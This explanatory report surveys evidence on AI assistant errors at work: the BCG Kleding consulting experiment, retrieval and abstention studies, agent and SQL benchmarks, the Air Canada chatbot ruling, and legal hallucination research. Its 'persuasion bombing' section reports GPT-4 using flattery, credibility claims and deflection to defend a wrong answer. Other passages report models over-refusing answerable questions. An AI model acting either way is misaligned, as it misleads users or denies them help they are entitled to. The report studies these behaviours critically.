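The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed what its figures meant. In an invented example, one brand's revenue grew by 10% a year and another's by 4%, so the first looks like the better investment. But a manager mentions in an interview that all of the first brand's growth came from opening new shops, and that the company has run out of places to open them. The figures are still correct, but they are no longer a good reason to choose the first brand.

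The designers started with the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews and revised it over several rounds of testing so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. GPT-4 tended to choose the wrong brand even when the prompt included the interviews as well as the figures. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that the model handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

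This error differs from the one about the notice period, where the model had never received the contract. Here the model had a document containing the deciding fact but gave that fact too little weight, so a right answer was possible from the information it had. According to Candelon and colleagues, consultants could solve the case by relying on their own judgment or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through more carefully.

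### More errors, better prose, less time

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Chose the wrong brand | 20 people | 35 people | 50 people |
| Coherence rating (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time | 2,260 seconds | 1,853 seconds | 1,571 seconds |

The numbers of people who chose the wrong brand are calculated from the percentages. In the two GPT-4 groups combined, 65.2% chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% in the group without AI. BCG's report describes this difference of 19 percentage points as a 23% drop in performance, because 65.2 is 23% lower than 84.5.

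A rough calculation gives an idea of how many consultants GPT-4 misled. Assume that GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, that a share $d$ of consultants accepted its recommendation, and that the rest did as well as those without AI. Then

$$0.845\,(1-d) = 0.706,$$

which makes $d$ about 16%. For the group that also had the overview, $d$ is about 29%. Most consultants who used GPT-4 still reached the right answer. But these were capable people working on a familiar kind of problem, with money at stake, and they would have done better without the tool.

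Skill gave consultants only limited protection against GPT-4's mistakes. Those who had solved the baseline case were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand, and those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely. But Candelon and colleagues found that GPT-4 reduced performance by 17% even among the best performers on the baseline.

BCG consultants and business students who did not know which brand was right rated each recommendation's coherence, meaning how clear, persuasive and well supported it was. Without AI, right answers averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33, so coherence was at least a weak clue to correctness. Using GPT-4 raised the rating of wrong answers by an estimated 1.8 points, or 1.4 with the overview. A wrong answer written with GPT-4 scored about 7, roughly a point higher than a right answer written without it. These estimates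 are imprecise because they rest on only 105 wrong answers, but a manager who picked the best-argued recommendation could easily have picked a wrong one.

The GPT-4 groups also finished 18% and 30% faster. A firm that tracked only turnaround time and the quality of the writing would have judged GPT-4 a clear success. The experiment doesn't show whether haste caused the errors. The consultants used well under 40 minutes of their hour on average, so the deadline can't have been the main reason.

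Many participants told BCG they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that the model produced those reasons after making its recommendation. It produced the words after "30" in the notice example in the same way.

### A warning that did not help

In the overview, consultants assigned to the business case saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the instructors cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such work. They still did worse than consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview.

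The gap between these two groups is less certain than the gap between either of them and the group without AI. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the overview runs from 22 points worse to 1 point better. So it isn't safe to conclude that the overview did harm, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. Another possibility is that better prompts produced more convincing wrong answers, which would fit the higher coherence ratings. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. BCG cautions that the result doesn't mean all training is ineffective.

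### The tasks GPT-4 did well

The product-development tasks had the opposite result. Consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and took it through 18 tasks, including market research, a slogan and a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could do them well from simple prompts.

Average quality rose from 4.38 out of 10 without AI to 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 plus the overview. The share of tasks completed rose from 82% to 91% and 93%. Consultants without AI took 84 minutes on average to reach the last task, while the GPT-4 groups took 61 and 65 minutes. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half, according to Harvard Business School.

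On these tasks, people did best when they left GPT-4's draft alone. Candelon and colleagues found that each 10% of divergence from the draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. Leaving the draft alone in the Kleding case would have produced a wrong answer. Consultants who used GPT-4 also came up with product ideas that were 41% less varied as a group.

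Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between these two kinds of task the *jagged technological frontier*. AI assistance improves people's work on tasks inside the frontier and makes it worse on tasks outside. The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides, even within one assignment. A consultant might get excellent help with a client's marketing plan and then bad advice on which brand to promote, with nothing in the AI's wording to signal the drop in quality.

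Each consultant worked on only one of the sets of tasks, so the experiment can't show that success with GPT-4 on one task makes a person careless on the next, though that is plausible. The plan that the researchers registered in advance also didn't include the idea of a jagged frontier.

The researchers could also check answers to the Kleding case for correctness, whereas they measured success on the product-development tasks only by ratings. In the Kleding case, ratings rose while accuracy fell, so some of the apparent gain in product development may also have come from more persuasive writing. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Shoe-design specialists who re-graded the work also preferred what consultants had produced with GPT-4, and adjusting for spelling and grammar errors barely changed the results. But a rating for writing quality would still miss a factual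 mistake in a well-written press release.

### How common such cases are

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the Kleding case because GPT-4 failed it and consultants could solve it. The result is good evidence that many users did not notice when they had crossed the frontier, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a consultant's work lies beyond it. They acknowledge that having only one such task is a limitation.

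How common these tasks are matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to use AI. In the experiment, access to GPT-4 led to about 19 more wrong answers per 100 attempts at the case. If a share $s$ of a firm's tasks resemble the case and AI causes no extra errors on the rest, the firm gets about $19s$ more wrong answers per 100 tasks. That is about 0.4 if $s$ is 2% and nearly 6 if it is 30%. The smaller increase might be acceptable in return for faster work on everything else, but the larger one probably isn't. The experiment didn't measure $s$, which will differ between firms and between models.

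### What happened when consultants objected

Some consultants suspected that GPT-4 might be wrong and questioned it. Randazzo, Lifshitz, Kellogg and colleagues studied logs of these conversations in a follow-up paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes what they found among 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers to the Kleding case.

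The researchers found three levels of response. When a consultant asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 added statistics and detail to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised greater effort or transparency, but still recommended the same brand. If the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of arguments, including calculations, claims about its own credibility and friendly appeals to a shared goal. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

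GPT-4 often appeared to agree with the consultants while it did this. It might call a consultant's objection correct, describe the error as minor and then repeat its conclusion. A user could mistake that for reconsideration.

In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and said that the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data. The researchers classify this as deflecting responsibility. The statement may also have been true, since consultants chose what to put in their prompts. If so, that consultant was relying on a model that had only half of the case.

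Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, gives the number of consultants in the study as 244, which matches the 119 and 125 people who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case when the two groups are added up. The 72 are probably those who challenged GPT-4. Walsh's total of 4,339 prompts fits that reading, because it averages about 18 prompts each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which is a lot for half an hour. If so, 172 consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat. Since 159 of the 244 chose the right brand, at least 87 must have done so without challenging it in the chat. Some of them presumably went back to the interview notes.

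Walsh gives no figure for how many of the 72 changed their minds or accepted the wrong brand, so the study shows more about GPT-4's replies than about their effect. Lifshitz still concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture" (having a person check what AI produces) "is compromised". This goes too far, because the evidence comes from one model and one case, in which most users found the right answer.

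Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, criticises the study for relying on a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a single correct answer. That doubt is reasonable for a question of business strategy, but 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand out of three, far more than the third expected from guessing. The consultants may share BCG's way of thinking, so their agreement doesn't prove that the brand would be the best investment for a real company.

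Downes also argues that the model was imitating how people respond when asked to validate an answer. That seems a better explanation than an intention to persuade. A question such as "Are you sure?" adds no new information about Kleding, and the conversation already contains a recommendation and arguments for it, so more arguments for the same brand are a likely continuation. The practical advice is much the same under either explanation. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which in this case would have meant rereading the interviews.

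### Whether a newer model would solve the case

GPT-4 is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that a new release can bring any particular task within AI's capabilities. They don't report rerunning the Kleding case with a later model, so it is unclear whether one would choose the right brand. There is some reason to expect it would, because prompting GPT-4 to think more carefully could already lead to the right answer, and many current assistants reason at length without being told to.

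The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, has since run a second large experiment, which tested whether AI could help workers do tasks beyond their own abilities. But in the Kleding case, the consultants were able to do the task themselves, and GPT-4 led some of them away from the right answer.

A closer parallel is a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona and described in Fortune (2026). The researchers asked several language models for guidance on a workplace problem and found that the models favoured advice that matched popular buzzwords over advice that suited the situation, a pattern they call "trendslop". GPT-4's error in the Kleding case was similar, because details specific to the company had too little influence on the answer. The finding leaves open how often a consultant using one of these models would notice that the advice was wrong.

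## Answers that depend on an organisation's own documents, data and rules

GPT-4 tended to fail the Kleding case even when the prompt contained every document it needed. A workplace assistant also has to find the right document among thousands, so it can fail before the model starts to write.

### How an assistant answers from internal documents

Most workplace assistants rely on retrieval. Software first splits the organisation's documents into short passages. When an employee asks a question, it ranks the passages by how many words they share with the question and how close they are to it in meaning. It adds the top few, often five or ten, to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. Legal search tools do the same with statutes and court decisions. The model has access only to the passages the search returned, so it can't distinguish a rule that doesn't exist from one that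 the search missed.

The notice question could go wrong at several points:

| Point of failure | In the notice example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| The document is not in the store | The signed contract is in a manager's inbox | Other contracts |
| The search misses the passage | The contract calls it a "termination period" | Passages that use the word "notice" |
| The search finds an old version | The original contract ranks above the amendment | A clear clause with the wrong number |
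| The passage is related but insufficient | The handbook requires "written notice" and gives no period | Half an answer |
| The rule is unwritten | The manager promised to accept 60 days | The written rule, without the exception |

The search can miss the relevant passage even in a well-kept store. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test on an archive of the wiki for the video game Minecraft. For 700 questions answerable from the archive, the search placed the passage with the answer among its top five results 91.0% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the model did not receive that passage.

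### Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer to a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means and what causes it is highly relevant, but doesn't name the laboratory.

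*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Google, distinguishes text that is relevant to a question from text that is sufficient to answer it. Retrieved text is *sufficient context* for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

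The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be correct. Joren and colleagues chose this so that software could apply the test without knowing the right answer. But it means even an outdated contract counts as sufficient if it has a clear notice clause.

To apply the definition at scale, the researchers had people label 115 pairs of questions and passages, then gave the same pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. The model's labels were 93% accurate. They then used it to label about 1,450 questions from three public question sets.

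Three large models from 2024 declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that giving a model any text may make it more confident.

A lower abstention rate isn't bad in itself, because the text often contained the answer. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and 77.4% of those questions came with enough text to answer them. A model that abstained only when its text was insufficient would have abstained on the other 22.6%, not far from Gemini's 18.6%.

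The 115 human-labelled pairs give clearer evidence of harm. The text was sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Abstained, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Selective risk, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 81% |
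| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 78% |

When the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, every model abstained at least half the time. But when they did answer, all except GPT-4o were wrong at least 70% of the time. With only 52 questions, the differences between models are rough estimates.

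Rashtchian and Juan report a starker result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. This probably overstates the effect, because the 10.2% seems to cover all questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the search had not found enough text. Those questions may have been harder anyway.

On the public question sets, large models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text, mostly because they had learned the answers in training. A rule of abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose those answers. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer, which raised accuracy on answered questions by 2–10%. For a firm's own rules, abstaining whenever the text is insufficient looks better, since the model won't have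 learned those rules in training.

### What later studies add

Studies from 2026 suggest that retrieval makes models guess when the passages seem to answer the question, but can make them less likely to guess when the passages are plainly unhelpful.

Thakur and colleagues asked 300 questions about Minecraft features that the wiki documented only after their archive's cutoff date. They tested 27 models, some both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 40 combinations. A single search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Joren and colleagues, because Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that the models couldn't answer, whereas Joren and colleagues' rates also include questions that the retrieved text had made answerable.

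The gain shrank when the models could search up to two more times. They correctly abstained less often in 30 of the 40 combinations, while their average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. An organisation that upgrades its assistant to search repeatedly could therefore get more wrong answers to questions its documents don't cover. Newer and larger models were no better at abstaining when the documents lacked the answer.

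Some models said that things they had no information about did not exist. One question asked how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides. The wiki first documented this item in July 2025. Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and so "would provide 0 armor points", but the right answer is 4. Similarly, a workplace assistant that has no record of last week's new leave policy could tell an employee that the firm doesn't offer such leave.

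Models are worse at recognising that a page doesn't answer a question when the page comes close to answering it. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that don't mention the answer with pages that give only its general category, such as a page that mentions bacterial pneumonia when the question asks which kind. When the page gave only the category, the share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 83.8% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2 and from 75.0% to 43.3% for Granite. These are small models, and they chose from a list of options. When they answered in their own words, they often gave the category itself, which is vague but not wrong. A handbook that requires "written notice" without saying how far in advance also gives only part of the answer.

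Larger models follow the same pattern. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), six models, including o4-mini and Kimi K2, abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when nothing they had retrieved seemed to support an answer, but on only 16–20% when everything did. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) also found that models erred mainly by answering when they should have abstained. It tested the same questions with sufficient and with insufficient text, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

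Poor retrieval can also make a model too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, reports that a basic search raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. When the search missed the relevant document, the models relied only on the passages they had and declined questions they might have answered from memory. Both models scored worse with the basic search than with no documents.

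### Outdated and conflicting documents

An outdated policy is more dangerous than a missing one because it reads like a complete answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested this by editing passages to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing one singer's name with another's. Setiawan instructed three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information.

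When the answer was missing from the text, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When the text included a passage edited to contain an error, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the error, so the models gave the false answer to about 26% of the questions. The instruction to check whether the text was sufficient failed to prevent this because the edited passage contained enough information to answer the question.

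In Setiawan's second check, the model answered once from the documents and once from memory, and abstained if the answers differed. This reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. The check would give little protection against an outdated house rule, such as a firm's old notice period, because the model has no memory of the rule and the check accepts the document's answer when the model has no confident answer of its own. The models tested were very small. Larger ones may be more likely to reject odd passages, but an old contract would not contain any.

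If the search returns both the old and new versions of a document, a model may detect the conflict. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between sources and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. But Claude also declined 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing superseded documents from the store avoids this trade-off, but someone has to keep track of which ones are superseded.

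### One question, four correct queries

Many business questions concern figures in a database and not text. The assistant writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it and reports the result. Suppose a manager asks in October 2026, "How many active customers did we have last year?" One possible query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-01-01'
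  AND order_date <  '2026-01-01';
```

This counts everyone who bought something in the calendar year 2025. But the firm might call a customer active if they logged in, and its financial year might run from April to March. Two definitions of "active" and two of "year" give four queries, here with invented totals:

| | January to December 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought at least once | 8,200 | 8,900 |
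| Logged in at least once | 12,600 | 13,500 |

All four queries run without error and count correctly. If the assistant misspells a column name, the database returns an error message and the assistant can try again, but if it picks the wrong definition, the manager gets a plausible number and no error message. The accuracy ceiling also applies if the model lacks the firm's definition.

The damage may appear only when somebody uses the number. Suppose the last board report counted buyers by calendar year and gave 7,900 for 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 8,200, a rise of about 4%. An assistant that counted logins would report 12,600, and the board would see growth of 59%. Real questions also involve more than two choices. An analyst might also have to decide whether to include test accounts, refunded orders and customers who have since closed their accounts. Those three extra choices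 would turn the four queries into 32.

A reader who knows SQL can find the assumed definition in the query, but most managers will see only the total unless the assistant's answer also includes that definition.

In tests, AI models query tidy public databases far more accurately than company databases. Each question in WikiSQL, an early test, concerns a single table, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). *Spider 2.0* (2024) contains 632 problems from real business workflows, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 21.3% of them. The comparable figure on the original Spider test was 91%, according to *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026). That paper also cites a study of LinkedIn's own system, which encountered ambiguous questions and changing table structures that the tests don't include.

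The 21.3% result is from 2024, and current models probably do much better. Missing context also doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Spider 2.0 tasks involve larger databases, longer queries and several steps. *BEAVER* (2024) tests the problem of unseen company data more directly. It uses three private data warehouses and queries from real usage logs, so the tables are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Models without special preparation did poorly on it as well.

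Spider 2.0 had the same problem as the active-customers example. Its maintainers at first supplied one reference query for each task. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that as more teams submitted solutions, the maintainers found that many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results, and they have had to keep updating the scoring. Many of the questions were ambiguous even though experts had written them for a test. Test scoring can be changed to accept every valid reading, but a figure in a firm's accounts has to follow the reading that the firm uses.

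### Agents that must follow company policy

Some assistants also act on what they find. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Banking, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an invented bank. The bank's products, rules and procedures are spread across 698 documents, and a task needs 18.6 of them on average. Another model plays the customer. The agent can search the documents, look up accounts and make changes, but it can discover some of its tools only by finding the documents that describe them. It passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

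One customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The agent must cancel the card instead, because of the bank's policy for that card and the customer's recent transactions.

GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did best in the original test, passing 25.5% of the 97 tasks. Without any documents, models averaged about 2%, so general knowledge of banking was almost never enough. When the researchers gave each model exactly the documents it needed, the best score was still 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so better retrieval would have fixed only a minority of the failures. Putting all 698 documents in the prompt worked worse than searching, with a top score of about 12%.

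About 23% of the failed attempts analysed involved inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards, though other accounts had referral bonuses too. The agents could have asked the customer to clarify. About 14.5% of failures came from rules that interact across products, and 5% from doing things in the wrong order. For example, the bank automatically rejects a credit-limit increase while a dispute is open, so an agent that files the customer's dispute first blocks the increase. In another 4%, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had approved a dispute.

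When each task was run four times, the successes were concentrated in certain tasks. One version of GPT-5.2 passed 24.7% of tasks on average (about 24 per run) and 13.4% on all four attempts (13 tasks). If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 0.4% of them four times in a row ($0.247^4$). So a firm could identify some kinds of request that an agent handles reliably, even if its average is poor.

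Scores have roughly doubled since then. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the current version of the test, Qwen3.8 Max scores 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 50.5%. The test has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third is less than one task and the order means little. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because *Learning on the Job* (2026) already used a revised version. The leading models still fail nearly half the tasks, although human reviewers had confirmed that every task could be done from the documents.

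The setting is artificial, which could raise or lower the scores. Language models wrote most of the bank's documents, and the researchers edited its policies to remove the contradictions that real policies contain. Real customers are also less consistent than simulated ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 tasks across a wider range of business software. An agent gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but scores zero on a task if it breaks any of that task's guardrails.

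### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that an error about a company's own policy can have legal consequences. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, decided the case.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket a few days later, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

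The airline did not allow such applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the airline's "Bereavement travel" page, which gave the correct rule and so contradicted the reply. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline, and an employee gave him an approximate fare, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying later.

In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal.

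The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone inaccurate information through a lack of reasonable care. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, that he had reasonably relied on the statement and that he had lost money as a result. The airline owed him this duty because he was its customer.

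Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's link to another page did not excuse Air Canada, which had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another or have to check one against the other. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which covered $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

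Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't explain why its answer was wrong. The chatbot may not have been a language model and could have been repeating an old script. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, however, and it weakens the case for relying on a common safeguard, attaching a link to each answer and leaving the user to check it. A link may help a diligent employee, but in this case it didn't shift responsibility from the company to the customer.

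### Error rates when the model has the whole document

Vendors and news articles often quote much lower error rates than these. Many of the lower rates come from tests in which the model summarises a document it has in full. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs the best-known test. It gives each model an article and asks for a summary. A second model then scores how well the article supports the summary, from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

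AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* reports that Vectara expanded the test to about 7,700 articles in areas including law, medicine and finance. In early results on the larger set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and far more capable model. These figures are second-hand and Google has since replaced both models, but they suggest that a firm shouldn't assume its most capable model summarises most faithfully.

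Such a test measures whether a model adds claims that the article doesn't support, but not whether the summary leaves out something important. A summary of a 40-page contract that omitted the notice clause could get a perfect score, and so could one that reported all of Kleding's figures and ignored the interviews. The test also can't show whether the article was out of date or the right one to read. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* adds that outsiders can't rerun the test because Vectara doesn't publish the articles, and warns against applying the results to other tasks.

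For an assistant that answers from internal documents, a low summarisation error covers only the final step. Suppose the store holds the current document for 90 of every 100 questions, the search finds the right passage for 91% of those, and the model reads it correctly 97% of the time. The employee then gets a correct, documented answer to

$$100 \times 0.90 \times 0.91 \times 0.97 \approx 79$$

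questions, although the vendor could truthfully quote an error rate of 3%. Whether the other 21 produce wrong answers or abstentions depends largely on how much the retrieved passages look like an answer.

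## Legal research and court filings

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that courts have dealt with 2,203 matters involving AI errors such as invented or misdescribed authorities, a count taken from a public database in October 2026. These errors occurred even though legal research should suit AI assistants better than questions about a firm's own rules. Courts publish their important decisions and publishers index them, so the text needed to check a citation is usually available.

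### Three errors and the checks that catch them

Lawyers support their arguments with *authorities*, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. Suppose a lawyer wants to show that a client validly ended a contract by email, and asks an AI tool for authorities. The answer could contain any of these errors:

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The tool cites a decision that no court ever made | A search for the case in a legal database |
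| Misdescribed case | The tool cites a real decision, but the court in it rejected notice by email | Reading the decision |
| Omitted authority | The tool leaves out a higher court's later ruling that notice must be on paper | Independent research into the same question |

Someone with no legal training can look up a citation in about a minute. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this.

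When an AI tool misdescribes a real case, searching for the citation is little help because the search will find the case. Only someone who reads the decision will discover the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case for the conditions for the defence, but the case does not support the answer.

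An omitted authority is even harder to catch, because the answer contains no citation to check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should cover the authorities a model leaves out as well as those it cites. It adds that whether an authority supports a claim depends on factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. For example, a decision that supported a claim in 2020 may no longer be good law.

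The first well-known invented cases appeared in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to a research database, used ChatGPT instead and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the judge punished them partly for standing by the citations when they could have corrected the record.

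### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal publishers offered retrieval from their own collections of statutes and decisions as the solution to hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025.

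The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without any documents. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't pick only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam materials, and 70 depended on where or when the law applied. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a decision.

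Graders with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer with no source, as incomplete. A fourth person re-marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed with 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
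|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate over all questions, but Practical Law's is that low because it gave no full, sourced answer to most of them. It could search only articles by the company's in-house lawyers, and its complete answers were wrong almost half the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools over all questions, but Magesh and colleagues found that the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when they did respond.

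Many of the errors were misdescribed cases. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime. The case is real, but in it the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. Westlaw's tool described a US Supreme Court decision as reversed by a Nebraska court, which has no power to do that. It also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases flagged as bad law, which would leave readers nothing to check in the answers most likely to be wrong.

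The researchers worked out likely causes of the errors from the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the errors by Lexis+ AI and 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of the Lexis+ AI errors and 61% of the Westlaw ones. So Westlaw's tool often had relevant documents but misread them, much as GPT-4 did with the Kleding interviews.

The dispute with the vendors was largely about what "hallucination" means. When LexisNexis released a new version of its tool, it said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, the citation to *Byrd* meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet it too. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw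 tool and granted it only after the researchers had released their first results.

A fairer objection is that the questions were deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues accept this and say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail on lawyers' everyday questions. The rates probably also miss most omitted authorities, because the graders counted a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true. The vendors have changed their products a great deal since the spring of 2024, so the figures are now useful mainly as a record of how far the results fell short of the advertising.

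### Newer tests of legal AI

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, all four products beat the lawyers, and their average scores were within 4 points of one another. So an AI tool's error rate doesn't by itself show that a firm would do better without it.

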